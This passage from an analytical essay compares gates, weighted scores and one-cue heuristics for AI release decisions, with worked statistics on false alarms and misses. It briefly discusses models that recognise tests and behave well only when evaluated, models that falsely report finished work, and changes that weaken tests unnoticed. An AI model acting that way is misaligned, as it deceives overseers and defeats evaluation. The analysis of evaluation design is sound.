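For a stricter test, a model from another company wrote 124 new cases. It had access to the policy and a public description of the gates, but not to the detectors or the earlier cases. The gates admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes in this set. The tuned score admitted the same 35, and the score with the example settings admitted 78.

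No detector fired on those 35 changes, so neither rule had anything to act on. Two were faults in the test setup. Eleven contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened a test in a way that the detectors don't cover. The detectors should have caught the other 16, which included passwords split across several lines and unfamiliar ways of switching tests off. A developer releasing a model would face the same problem, since neither a gate nor a score can respond to a danger that no check detects.

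### Graded results

The proof about cutoffs holds only for yes-or-no signals, but many safety checks produce graded scores. With graded scores, a weighted sum can no longer produce the same decisions as a set of gates.

With the five equally weighted checks and a minimum of 0.80 on each, a weighted score stops every model that fails a check only if the cutoff on the total is at least 0.96. A model that scores just under 0.80 on one check and 1.00 on the other four has a total just under (4 × 1.00 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.96, so any lower cutoff would let some failing models through. But a cutoff of 0.96 also stops a model that scores 0.90 on every check, well above the minimum.

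Under the gates, a model can fall short of a perfect score by up to 0.20 on each check, or 1.00 across all five. To reach a weighted score of 0.96, it can fall short by only 0.20 across all five. If the scores of models that pass every gate were spread evenly and independently between 0.80 and 1.00, only one in 120 would reach 0.96.

The developer would have to lower the cutoff to 0.80 to approve every model that passes the gates, but would then also approve the model that scores 0.40 on deception. At any cutoff in between, the developer would reject some models that pass every gate and release some that fail one.

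Unequal weights make a weighted score match a veto less closely. If the weights sum to 1, the cutoff must be at least 1 − *w*(1 − *t*) to stop every model that fails a check with weight *w* and minimum *t*. For a given minimum, a lower weight therefore requires a higher cutoff. A check with a weight of 0.05 and a minimum of 0.80 requires a cutoff of at least 0.99.

The developer could convert each result to a pass or a fail before adding them up, and the earlier proof would then apply again. But the sum would ignore how well or badly the model did on each check, so it would work as a set of gates.

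### Formulas between a sum and a gate

Several other formulas limit how much a good result can make up for a bad one. The table applies five formulas to the earlier example, with equal weights and a cutoff of 0.80. The last column gives the lowest deception score (to two decimals) that would let a model pass if its other four results were perfect.

| Formula | Deception 0.40, others 0.95 | Deception 0.78, others 0.95 | 0.81 on every check | Lowest deception score that can pass |
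|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.84, approve | 0.92, approve | 0.81, approve | 0.00 |
| Geometric mean | 0.799, stop | 0.91, approve | 0.81, approve | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.75, stop | 0.91, approve | 0.81, approve | 0.44 |
| Weighted sum with a floor of 0.60 | 0.84, stop | 0.92, approve | 0.81, approve | 0.60 |
| Lowest result | 0.40, stop | 0.78, stop | 0.81, approve | 0.80 |

If a model's score is its lowest result, requiring a score of at least 0.80 is the same as having five gates at 0.80. If the gates have different minimums, the developer can divide each result by its own minimum and require the lowest ratio to be at least 1.

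One objection to this formula is that a single badly calibrated part can dominate the decision. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point this out in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, which proposes a four-part score for whether a model's written mathematical reasoning supports its answer. The sceptical engineer makes the same complaint about noisy tests, and it applies equally to gates.

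It also matters when the lowest result is taken. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assessing models under the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Its worst-case option takes the model's lowest score on each test item across several conditions, then averages those scores over a group of items. If the lowest score is 100 on nine items and 10 on the tenth, the average is still 91. Readers might expect a "worst case" score to work more like a veto.

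Shukla and colleagues use a geometric mean instead. In their comparison, three parts of the score are 0.9 and the fourth is zero. The ordinary average is about 0.68, while the geometric mean and the lowest result are both zero. They call the geometric mean non-compensatory for this reason, although good results can still make up for a low but nonzero one, as in the earlier example.

The OECD handbook is stricter. It treats the weights in both sums and geometric means as rates of exchange, and advises against both methods when no gain in one area should make up for a loss in another. In a geometric mean, the lower a result is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further loss. With equal weights, a model that scores 0.40 on deception and 0.95 on jailbreaks would need to gain about 0.024 on jailbreaks to offset a further loss of 0.01 on deception. In a sum with equal weights, it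 would need to gain only 0.01, whatever its scores.

This changing rate has drawn criticism in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 the index switched from an ordinary average to a geometric mean so that its three parts would no longer be perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains. A paper published by UNDP, the UN agency behind the index, discusses the economist Sudhir Anand's objection that the same gain in life expectancy now adds more to the score of a rich, educated country than to that of a poor one. Likewise, the same improvement in honesty would add more to a model's safety score if the model also did well on biology, and it is hard to see why a developer would want that.

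The EU tool also uses a geometric mean to combine a model's safety score with its capability, using weights the user chooses. Higher capability lowers the result. With equal weights, a model with a safety score of 50 and a capability of 30 gets 59, and a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 70 gets 49. Letting low capability partly make up for a low safety score seems reasonable here, because a weak model that behaves badly may do less harm than a strong one that behaves somewhat better.

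A low result pulls down the harmonic mean, which is the number of results divided by the sum of their reciprocals, more than it pulls down an ordinary average. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean to combine a model's safety score with the share of harmless requests it answers. A model that scores 99 on safety but answers only 20% of harmless requests would average 59.5, but its harmonic mean is about 33. Each check has less effect when there are more of them, so a model with a deception score of 0.45 could still pass in the five-check example.

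A sum with a floor requires the total to reach the cutoff and every result to reach the floor. The floor is a gate with a lower minimum. It must be lower than the cutoff for the total to matter, because five results of at least 0.80 always average at least 0.80. With a floor of 0.60, the developer stops the model that scores 0.40 on deception but lets strong results elsewhere make up for a 0.78, which might fall short of 0.80 only because of noise.

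The developer can also require a higher total than the gates would. With a floor of 0.60 and a cutoff of 0.90, it would release the model that scored 0.78 on deception and stop the one that scored 0.81 on every check. Five gates at 0.80 would stop the first model and release the second.

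## The conditions under which relying on one cue works

Whether a sum, a set of gates or a one-cue rule is most accurate depends on the *environment*, the statistical structure of the decision. This includes how the cues relate to the outcome and to each other, how noisy they are, and how many past cases there are to learn from. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the term *ecological rationality* for the match between a rule and its environment. In their view, no rule is accurate or inaccurate in itself, so researchers should ask which environments it succeeds and fails in.

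### The test on 20 data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the best-known test of take-the-best in 1999. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the 20 data sets covered outcomes such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each set had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers split each set in half at random, fit each rule on one half, and then used it to compare pairs from the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times.

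*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) lists the average accuracy on the new pairs. Multiple regression finds the weights that best fit the known cases. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from all the cues as if they were independent.

| Rule | Yes-or-no cues | Graded cues |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Count of favourable cues | 69% | |
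| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 65% | |

Regression fitted the learning halves best, but with yes-or-no cues it did worse than take-the-best on new pairs. Take-the-best also looked up an average of only 2.4 cues per pair, while regression used all of them, an average of 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to predict the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to trail regression by 5 to 10 percentage points.

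The lead over regression disappeared when the researchers kept the full values of graded cues, such as a city's average temperature. Both rules improved, and they tied at 76%. The lead had appeared when the researchers split those cues at the median to make them yes-or-no, which discards information. Many safety checks produce graded scores, so the tie is probably the better guide for an AI developer.

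An average over 20 data sets is also a poor guide to whether a one-cue rule will work for a particular decision. Judging that requires knowing which features of an environment help such a rule.

### Steeply unequal weights

Non-compensatory weights guarantee that take-the-best agrees with a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues, but few real environments have them. Gigerenzer and colleagues found such weights in 4 of the 20 data sets. Şimşek fitted many linear models to each of 51 data sets, and in 32 of those sets, fewer than 1% of the models had non-compensatory weights.

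Katsikopoulos and Martignon found a related condition that uses validity, which Gigerenzer and Brighton summarise. If cue *i* has validity *v*ᵢ, the odds that it is right are *o*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ / (1 − *v*ᵢ). When the cues err independently of each other, no rule can beat take-the-best if each cue's odds are greater than the product of all the later odds:

*o*ᵢ > *o*ᵢ₊₁ × *o*ᵢ₊₂ × … × *o*ₙ

For example, validities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 give odds of 9, 2.33 and 1.5. Suppose the top cue favours option A and the other two favour option B, so take-the-best chooses A. The combined odds for B are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, which is less than 9, so A is right about 72% of the time. With validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the odds are 4, 3 and 2.33. Take-the-best still chooses A, but the combined odds for B are now 3 × 2.33 = 7, which is more than 4, so A is right only about 36% of the time.

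Hogarth and Karelaia calculated how several simple rules perform as the cues' weights become more equal. One rule, a hybrid, counts the favourable cues and uses take-the-best only to break ties. Another chooses an option that is at least as good on every cue, or guesses if there isn't one. The table gives their results for three yes-or-no cues, assuming no noise and correctly ranked cues.

| Rule | Steep weights | Flatter weights |
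|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 100% | 96% |
| Hybrid | 96% | 100% |
| Count, guessing on ties | 86% | 89% |
| At least as good on every cue, otherwise guess | 84% | 84% |

With four cues, take-the-best fell from 100% to 94% as the weights went from steepest to flattest, while the hybrid rose from 93% to 98%. So the more the lesser cues can outweigh the top one, the better counting first works. Take-the-best still lost only a few points, which suggests that a developer would lose little by using it in a moderately compensatory environment, provided it had ranked the cues correctly.

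One check can plausibly deserve far more weight than the others when they all measure the same ability. For example, OpenAI's specialists got GPT-6 Astra to break into a real web browser, which is probably stronger evidence of hacking ability than a whole set of exercise scores. A single check seems less likely to provide most of the evidence about everything a model might do wrong.

### Dominance

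One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any sensible rule then chooses the dominant option, so a person can stop at the first cue on which the options differ, because the remaining cues would not change the choice.

A weaker relation, *cumulative dominance*, has nearly the same effect. Suppose model A passes the first and third checks and model B passes only the second. Neither dominates the other, but if the weights run from largest to smallest, A's lead on the first check outweighs B's lead on the second, and A also leads on the third. A therefore wins under any weights in that order. In general, one option wins if, as its leads and deficits are added up in order of weight, its running total is never below zero and is above zero at least once.

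Şimşek measured how often these relations occur in 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, ecology, business and sport, each with between 12 and 601 objects. The first two rows of the table include pairs that tie completely.

| Average share of pairs | Graded cues | Yes-or-no cues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| First differing cue agrees with the weighted sum | 83% | 93% |

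This explains how one-cue rules can do well even though steep weights are rare. In most pairs, the later cues either support the first one or are too weak to reverse it. Deciding by the first cue that differed achieved, on average, 93.5% of the weighted rule's accuracy with graded cues and 97.6% with yes-or-no cues. However, Şimşek took the cue order from the weighted rule, so these figures are for a one-cue rule with a good order. A person who has to find the order alone may do worse.

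Dominance also accounts for much of the simple rules' accuracy in the test on 20 data sets. Hogarth and Karelaia reanalysed the data, using at most five cues from each set, and found that in about two-thirds of the pairs one option dominated or the two had identical cues. All the simple rules do equally well on such pairs. Choosing the dominant option and guessing otherwise was right 68% of the time, and take-the-best and its simple competitors did only 3 or 4 percentage points better.

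Dominance is likely to be less common than this in release decisions. Astra, for instance, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some checks but not on others, so neither model dominated the other. A new model is also usually more capable than its predecessor, which counts against it on tests of dangerous capability. When a developer judges a single model, the nearest equivalent to dominance is doing well on every check, and the developer would release such a model under either gates or weighted scores. The choice of rule matters when the results conflict, and data sets full of dominance provide the least guidance for those cases.

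### Overlap between cues

Cues overlap when they tend to support the same conclusion, so a person who has seen one can roughly predict what the others would add.

Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, tested how much this matters with the German cities and with new data on 149 Italian, 74 American and 66 British cities. For each cue, they counted how often it agreed with the combined evidence of the others. Whether a city has been an exposition site distinguishes 28% of pairs of German cities, agreeing with the other cues in 26% of pairs and disagreeing in 2%. Whether a city is in the industrial belt agrees with the other cues in only 11% of pairs and disagrees in 19%.

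They then asked how many more cues a person would have to look up, after the first one that differs, for a full search to have less than a 5% chance of reversing the decision. In the Italian data, no pair needed any more cues as long as the person searched in order of validity and took the overlap into account. Without either condition, some pairs needed a longer search. The results for the German cities were much the same. In the American and British data, neither condition made much difference, possibly because there were fewer cues.

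Lee and Zhang measured whether more evidence would change a decision, not whether the decision was right. Take-the-best was right for 68% to 75% of pairs in the four countries, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of naive Bayes in each country.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, examined how overlap interacts with the steepness of the cues. They calculated the accuracy of simple rules with three graded cues, measuring each cue's strength by its correlation with the outcome. Their version of take-the-best ignores small differences, as Δ-inference does. They also included a rule that uses only the strongest cue.

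| Strength of the three cues | Little overlap | More overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Steep, each half as strong as the one before | Take-the-best does best | The strongest cue alone does best |
| Flatter | Take-the-best or equal weights | The strongest cue alone is among the best |
| Equal | Equal weights do best | |

Overlap also made the choice of rule less important, because the rules gave the same answer more often. Across the environments in which Hogarth and Karelaia simulated agreement, any two of the simple rules agreed on 70% to 92% of pairs. Take-the-best can do well even when the cues are uncorrelated, as they showed in their earlier paper.

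OpenAI's four tests of laboratory troubleshooting in biology probably overlap a good deal, so one of them might substitute for the others. A biology test and a deception test probably overlap much less, so a developer that used only one of them to decide on a release would be ignoring evidence it could not have predicted from that test's result.

Test results can also overlap because the tests share a flaw. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave well on every test of its conduct, and the results will agree because they are all wrong in the same direction. Apollo Research faced this problem with Astra, and a second test of the same kind would not have helped much.

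### Few past cases and the bias-variance argument

Statisticians explain the success of simple rules by dividing the error of a prediction into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, explain bias and variance by imagining the same method fitted to many samples of the same size. Bias is the gap between the method's average answer and the truth. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

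A simple, biased method can be more accurate than a flexible one when data are scarce, but it can lose that advantage as data increase. Suppose the true number of harmful incidents a month is 10. A flexible method's estimates average 10, with a variance of 16. A simple method's estimates average 12, a bias of 2, with a variance of 1. Leaving noise aside, the flexible method has a mean squared error of 16 and the simple one 2² + 1 = 5. With ten times as much data, the variances would fall to roughly 1.6 and 0.1. The flexible method's error would then be about 1.6 and the simple one's about 4.1, because more data does not remove bias.

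Brighton and Gigerenzer give a business example, predicting which customers will buy again. Experienced managers use a cutoff, such as nine months without a purchase, and treat everyone past it as lost. Wübben and Wangenheim compared this kind of rule with a statistical model of how often people buy and when they drop out. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and predicted the next 40. The managers' rule was right for 83% of clothing customers and the model for 75%. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both were right for 77%.

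Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that accounts for this dependence by recalculating each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. That version fit known data better, but the original rule was more accurate on new pairs of German cities. The original rule also beat a neural network and several other machine-learning methods.

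Take-the-best does not always have the advantage. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built two artificial environments. In one, every cue was as closely tied to the outcome as possible, and take-the-best predicted better than the more elaborate version. In the other, the cues were independent and their weights steeply unequal, which is supposed to be ideal for take-the-best, but it predicted worse. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so the difference came almost entirely from variance. When weights are steep, take-the-best can therefore represent an environment correctly but may still learn it poorly from a small sample.

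Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested how accurate rules are when they are trained on very little data. On 19 of the 20 data sets, they trained each rule on between two and ten objects, repeating this 5,000 times for each sample size. Take-the-best with graded cues was the most accurate rule at every sample size from three objects up. With seven objects it was right 74% of the time, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half of each data set. Regression with graded cues was more accurate than a plain count of favourable cues only once it had nine objects.

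The rule's accuracy depended much more on the *direction* of each cue, that is, whether a high value points to a high or a low outcome, than on the order of the cues. With two objects, accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with the number of directions that the rule got right. Even two objects gave the right direction about 60% of the time, and ten gave it 80% of the time. Small samples were much less useful for finding the right order. With two to eight objects, the rule was more likely to misplace all three of the most valid cues than to place even one of them correctly. But accuracy had a correlation of no more than 0.2 with how close the rule's order came to the true one.

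An AI developer has few past releases to learn from, so it has good reason to distrust finely tuned weights. If it fitted 12 weights to 15 releases, the weights would mostly reflect chance features of those releases.

Scarce data alone are not a reason to prefer one cue over a count of them all, however, because a count with equal weights is also simple and requires estimating only the direction of each cue. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work by Einhorn and Hogarth showing that a count beats regression when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues overlap. A developer with few releases and many checks meets at least the second condition.

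Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that take-the-best is more accurate than a count in most small environments where information is scarce, meaning that the number of yes-or-no cues is no more than log₂ *N*, where *N* is the number of objects. For 20 models log₂ *N* is about 4.3, so a developer with five or more pass-or-fail checks is outside that range, which may favour counting. Extra cues help a count more than they help take-the-best, because they can correct the count's mistakes. However, take-the-best did better than a count in nearly all the small samples that Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried with graded cues. The evidence supports a simple rule for a developer with a short history, but does not clearly favour one of the two.

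### Noise

Noise is variation in the outcome that the cues cannot explain. It makes every rule less accurate, but it harms flexible methods most because they fit the noise as if it were a pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore expect simple rules to become more accurate relative to complex ones as noise increases.

When simple rules are compared with each other, though, noise narrows the differences in their accuracy. In their earlier paper, Hogarth and Karelaia simulated environments with four yes-or-no cues, added random error to the outcomes, and used half the cases to estimate the order of the cues. With steep weights and no error, take-the-best was right 91% of the time, and choosing by dominance alone was right 70% of the time. With a medium amount of error, dominance alone came within 5 percentage points of the other rules in all but one environment. With a large amount, every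 rule was right close to 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Noise also made it harder to find the cue order that take-the-best relies on. At the medium noise level, the most important cue ranked first in the sample only about half the time. If the wrong cue ranks first, a one-cue rule makes the same mistake in every pair where that cue differs.

A one-cue rule is safer in this situation if it stops only when two cues point to the same option. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe this *confirmation rule*, which Karelaia proposed. It works well when the person knows little about the validity of the cues and can look them up easily, and it is not sensitive to their order. The sceptical test engineer who would run a second honesty test before believing a score of 0.40 reasons similarly. A second test takes little effort if it is automatic, but some tests take a team of specialists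 several weeks.

It is hard to say how noisy release decisions are. The harm a model does depends on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how people respond, and test scores do not measure these factors. Even a perfect set of checks would probably leave much of the variation in harm unexplained. If so, no rule for combining the checks is likely to improve accuracy much.

### Ranking checks without a record of harm

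For severe harm, a developer has almost no record from which to calculate the validity of its checks.

Suppose a developer has released 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and none has contributed to a mass-casualty attack. No pair differs in outcome, so every check has zero right and zero wrong answers, and its validity is undefined (0/0). If one model does contribute to an attack, 19 pairs differ, all of which involve that model. A check on which it happened to score worst would then have a validity of 1, based on a single event.

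A longer history would still leave two further problems. Hogarth and Karelaia point out that an employer choosing between job candidates normally sees only how the chosen one performs. Similarly, a developer that stops a release never learns what the model would have done if released. A correct warning can also look mistaken, because the developer may respond to it by adding safeguards that prevent the harm.

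Developers can more easily estimate the validity of checks for common, milder failures. For example, users encounter false reports of finished work often enough for a developer to compare the rate in use with the rate in its tests, and so estimate the validity of those tests reasonably well. But a good record on false reports would not show how well a biology test predicts an attack.

So for severe harm, the order of the cues has to come from judgement. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested how well judgement can replace data. They asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues from ten of the data sets, including whether a higher value of each cue meant a higher or lower outcome. The students got the direction right 67% of the time. The researchers then ran take-the-best using the direction most students had chosen for each cue, and ranked the cues by how strongly the students agreed.

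| Accuracy of take-the-best | Learned from half the data | From the students' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven data sets that matched intuition | 68% | 68% |
| Three data sets that did not | 68% | 42% |

Judgement worked as well as data when intuition was sound, but otherwise the rule did worse than a coin toss. One of the misleading data sets covered highway accidents. There were fewer accidents on stretches with higher speed limits, although many people would expect more.

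Safety checks could mislead in a similar way. A very low rate of misbehaviour could mean that the model is safe, or that it has become better at spotting tests. Experts in AI safety presumably have better intuitions about this than students have about highways, but it is hard to tell how much better without outcomes to check their intuitions against.

Letting experienced people weigh everything in their heads also has weaknesses. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) reviewed research on 252 judgement tasks, in which about 5,000 participants made some 320,000 judgements from several cues. They scored participants on how well their weights matched the best ones and how consistently they applied them. The average score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, and Hogarth and Karelaia calculated that people need about 0.7 to outdo a well-chosen simple rule. Experts did no better than novices who had practised the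 task.

But the simple rule's advantage depended on ordering the cues correctly. In the tasks with three cues, average human weighing did at least as well as take-the-best with the cues in random order. A developer unsure how to order its cues therefore can't count on take-the-best to improve on its leaders' judgement. For people who don't know which cue is the most important, Hogarth and Karelaia recommend the hybrid, which counts the cues first and uses their order only to break ties.

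A set of gates needs no ranking, so it avoids part of this problem, but its minimum scores are just as hard to justify without a record of harm.

### Validity and importance

A developer that doesn't know the validities of its checks may rank them by importance, with the worst danger first. This order can be the reverse of the order by validity, as in a hypothetical record of 100 pairs of models.

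A developer wants to know which model in each of 100 pairs did more harm in total. In 99 of the pairs, the models differ only in how much fraud they enabled. In the remaining pair, one model helped someone carry out a biological attack. Together, a fraud check and a biology check can distinguish the models in every pair.

| | Right on the 99 fraud pairs | Right on the attack pair | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
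| Fraud check | 80 | no | 0.80 |
| Biology check | 50 | yes | 0.51 |

Take-the-best puts the fraud check first and is right 80% of the time, but it picks the wrong model in the one pair where a mistake is catastrophic. A developer that puts the biology check first avoids that catastrophe but is right only 51% of the time. Putting the biology check first may well be the better choice, although the accuracy results for take-the-best do not support it.

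The studies behind those results mostly count every mistake equally, so confusing two cities of similar size counts as much as confusing a town with a capital. Hogarth and Karelaia repeated their calculations with a penalty that grew with the square of the difference between the two options, and the simple rules kept the same ranking. But they assumed that outcomes follow a bell curve, in which no single case outweighs all the others. They also penalised errors in both directions equally, whereas releasing a dangerous model and stopping a safe one may cause very different amounts of harm.

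The example also depends on adding fraud and an attack into one total. Take-the-best needs a single outcome for every cue to predict, such as the number of inhabitants. Safety checks usually concern different outcomes. A biology test is not designed to predict fraud, so its failure to do so is not a flaw. If the developer keeps the dangers separate, it can assess how valid each check is for its own danger, but it cannot use those results to rank all the checks from best to worst.

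Ranking by importance therefore reflects a developer's priorities. The developer can defend the ranking by arguing that some harms are irreversible or kill many people, and others can dispute it on the same grounds, but measuring accuracy can't settle the disagreement. A developer that ranks biological weapons first still has to find out whether its biology tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

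## Error rates: false alarms and misses under each rule

Studies of take-the-best mostly report only the share of correct answers. A developer needs separate rates for false alarms and misses, because a rule can lower one by raising the other. The developer can calculate both rates for gates and for weighted scores by making a few assumptions about the noise in its checks.

### How false alarms add up

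Suppose a developer runs ten checks, each for a different danger, and uses every check as a gate. A higher result indicates a more dangerous model. Each result is the model's true value plus random noise, which follows a bell curve centered on 0. Results are measured in standard deviations of this noise. A safe model has a true value of 0 on every check, and the noise is independent across checks.

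A gate that fails every model with a result above 1.64 wrongly fails 5% of safe models. A safe model passes all ten gates with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the developer stops 40% of its safe models. With 20 gates it would stop 64% of them.

Suppose an unsafe model has a true value of 2 on one check and 0 on the others. The gate for that check catches the model 64% of the time. The developer can lower the total false-alarm rate to about 5% by raising each threshold to 2.58, so that each gate wrongly fails only 0.5% of safe models. But the same gate then catches the unsafe model only 28% of the time.

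| Threshold of each gate | Safe models that one gate fails | Safe models that ten gates stop | Unsafe models that the relevant gate catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 36% | 99% | 95% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 5% | 28% |

Correlation between the checks reduces false alarms, because a safe model that fails one check by chance is more likely to fail others too. If the noise in every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.5, ten gates at 1.64 stop about 25% of safe models instead of 40%.

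Adding gates increases false alarms but not misses. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, shows this for a buyer of upholstery fabric who has separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, and accepts a fabric only if it passes every test. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a fabric that falls short of its standard, the full set of tests also has at most a 5% chance of passing a substandard fabric. This is true for any number of tests, correlated or not, because a substandard fabric still has to pass the test for the standard it misses. The buyer's risk is highest with a fabric that narrowly misses one standard and is excellent on all the others, which is also the kind of substandard fabric that a weighted score is most likely to pass.

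Under stronger assumptions, Berger uses a theorem by Lehmann to show that no other rule with the same guarantee accepts more good fabric, as long as that rule never rejects a fabric for doing better on a test. This is a good argument for gates when a product must meet every standard. But gates can still cause many false alarms. In the first row of the table, the developer limits misses to 5% and stops nearly every safe model.

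Drug trials have the same problem, with effective drugs in place of safe models. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, discusses trials in which a drug must succeed on two measures. If the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit on each, and the measures are independent, an effective drug succeeds on both only 64% of the time. To make up for this, the FDA recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit on each measure. It rejects suggestions to loosen the standard for each measure instead.

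A developer can also improve its tests. For ten gates to stop only 5% of safe models and still catch 95% of unsafe ones, a danger has to shift a check's score by about 4.2 standard deviations of the noise instead of 2. Averaging repeated runs of a check divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs, so reaching 4.2 would take between four and five times as many runs.

This works only if the runs are independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that many prompts in a typical safety test come from the same few templates. If each template produces 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

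With plenty of data, a developer can look for many problems at once without losing much sensitivity. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a search for new kinds of failure in simulated use of a model. The researchers assume that they will notice any kind that appears at least ten times. They allow a 5% chance overall of overlooking any sufficiently common kind, and divide that by the largest number of new kinds they expect. If the maximum is 20 kinds, each gets 0.25%. To keep the chance of a miss that low, a kind has to be common enough to appear about 21 times on average, compared with 16 if there were only one kind to find.

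Real checks can be much worse than the ones in the table. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) reports how a set of automatic checks performed on 175 broken and 175 acceptable software builds. The most useful check, for script errors, caught about a quarter of the broken builds and wrongly rejected about 5% of the acceptable ones. Three other checks rejected 96% to 100% of both groups. As gates, they would have stopped nearly every acceptable build, so a developer should measure a check's false-alarm rate before letting it block a release.

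### Concentrated and spread-out dangers

Weighted scores also cause false alarms, so a fair comparison gives both rules the same overall false-alarm rate. A 5% rate requires a threshold of 2.57 on each of ten independent gates, or 0.52 on a plain average of the ten results. The threshold for the average is lower because averaging ten independent results reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.32.

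If an unsafe model has a true value of 2 on one check and 0 on the rest, its average rises by only 0.2, which the noise easily hides. The average stops the model 16% of the time, and the gates stop it 32%. The gate for that danger accounts for most of the 32%. In the other cases, a different gate fails by chance.

The average does better when a danger shows on many checks. To compare dangers of equal strength, the table keeps the sum of each danger's squared true values at 4, so a danger that shows equally on all ten checks has a true value of 0.63 on each.

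| Checks on which the danger shows | True value on each | Caught by gates | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 32% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 24% | 64% |

When the danger shows on all ten checks, each sign is usually too weak to make the model fail a gate, but together they raise the average by 0.63. The average detects the danger more often than the gates do once it shows on at least three checks.

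The choice of rule matters more when the danger is stronger. At twice the strength, gates catch 93% of dangers that show on one check, while the average catches 35%. If the danger shows equally on all ten checks, gates catch 64% and the average catches 99%.

Correlated noise lowers the average's catch rate more than the gates', because noise that the checks share does not cancel out when their scores are averaged. Suppose every pair of checks has a correlation of 0.3 and the developer adjusts both rules to keep false alarms at 5%. For a danger that affects all ten checks at the original strength, the average's catch rate drops from 64% to 27%, and the gates' rate drops from 24% to 20%. For a danger that affects only one check, the average's rate drops from 16% to 9%, while the gates' rate stays at 32%.

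Statisticians call a signal *sparse* if it affects few measurements and *dense* if it affects many. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two standard ways to detect such signals. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) adds up the squares of the results. The Max test uses only the largest result, as a set of gates with equal thresholds does.

If only one of *p* measurements contains a signal, ANOVA needs a signal strength of about *p*^(1/4) to detect it reliably, while the Max test needs only about √(2 log *p*). For a million measurements, those strengths are about 32 and 5. ANOVA is close to the best possible test when at least √*p* of the measurements contain a signal (100 of 10,000), and the Max test is best when no more than *p*^(1/4) do (10 of 10,000). Between those limits, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a third method, *higher criticism*,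 which compares the number of results above a threshold with the number expected by chance, at many thresholds.

These results support the pattern in the table, but they apply to very large numbers of measurements and do not show how to handle ten checks. ANOVA also differs from a weighted score because it squares each result, so an unusually good result cannot cancel a bad one.

A developer often won't know how a danger will show. The ability to help with a biological weapon probably shows on only a few checks, while a general tendency to cut corners might show weakly on many tests of conduct. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026), which presents a method for finding changes in large data sets, combines a sum with a maximum so that researchers don't need to know how many measurements have changed. A developer could similarly allow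 2.5% false alarms for the gates and 2.5% for the average, and stop a model that fails either. This combined rule would catch at least 23% of dangers of strength 2 that show on one check and at least 52% of those that show equally on all ten.

Drug trials also use combined measures, because a single kind of event may be too rare to show a clear effect. Trials of heart drugs often count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together. The FDA warns that the combined count can improve while the most serious part gets worse, so researchers have to look at each part separately.

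### How likely a danger has to be to stop a release

To choose a cutoff, the developer also has to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a safe model, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. Compared with holding the model back, releasing it brings an average gain of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. The gain is positive if

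*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss is 999 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds, using the harm from releasing an unsafe model and the harm from an unnecessary delay.

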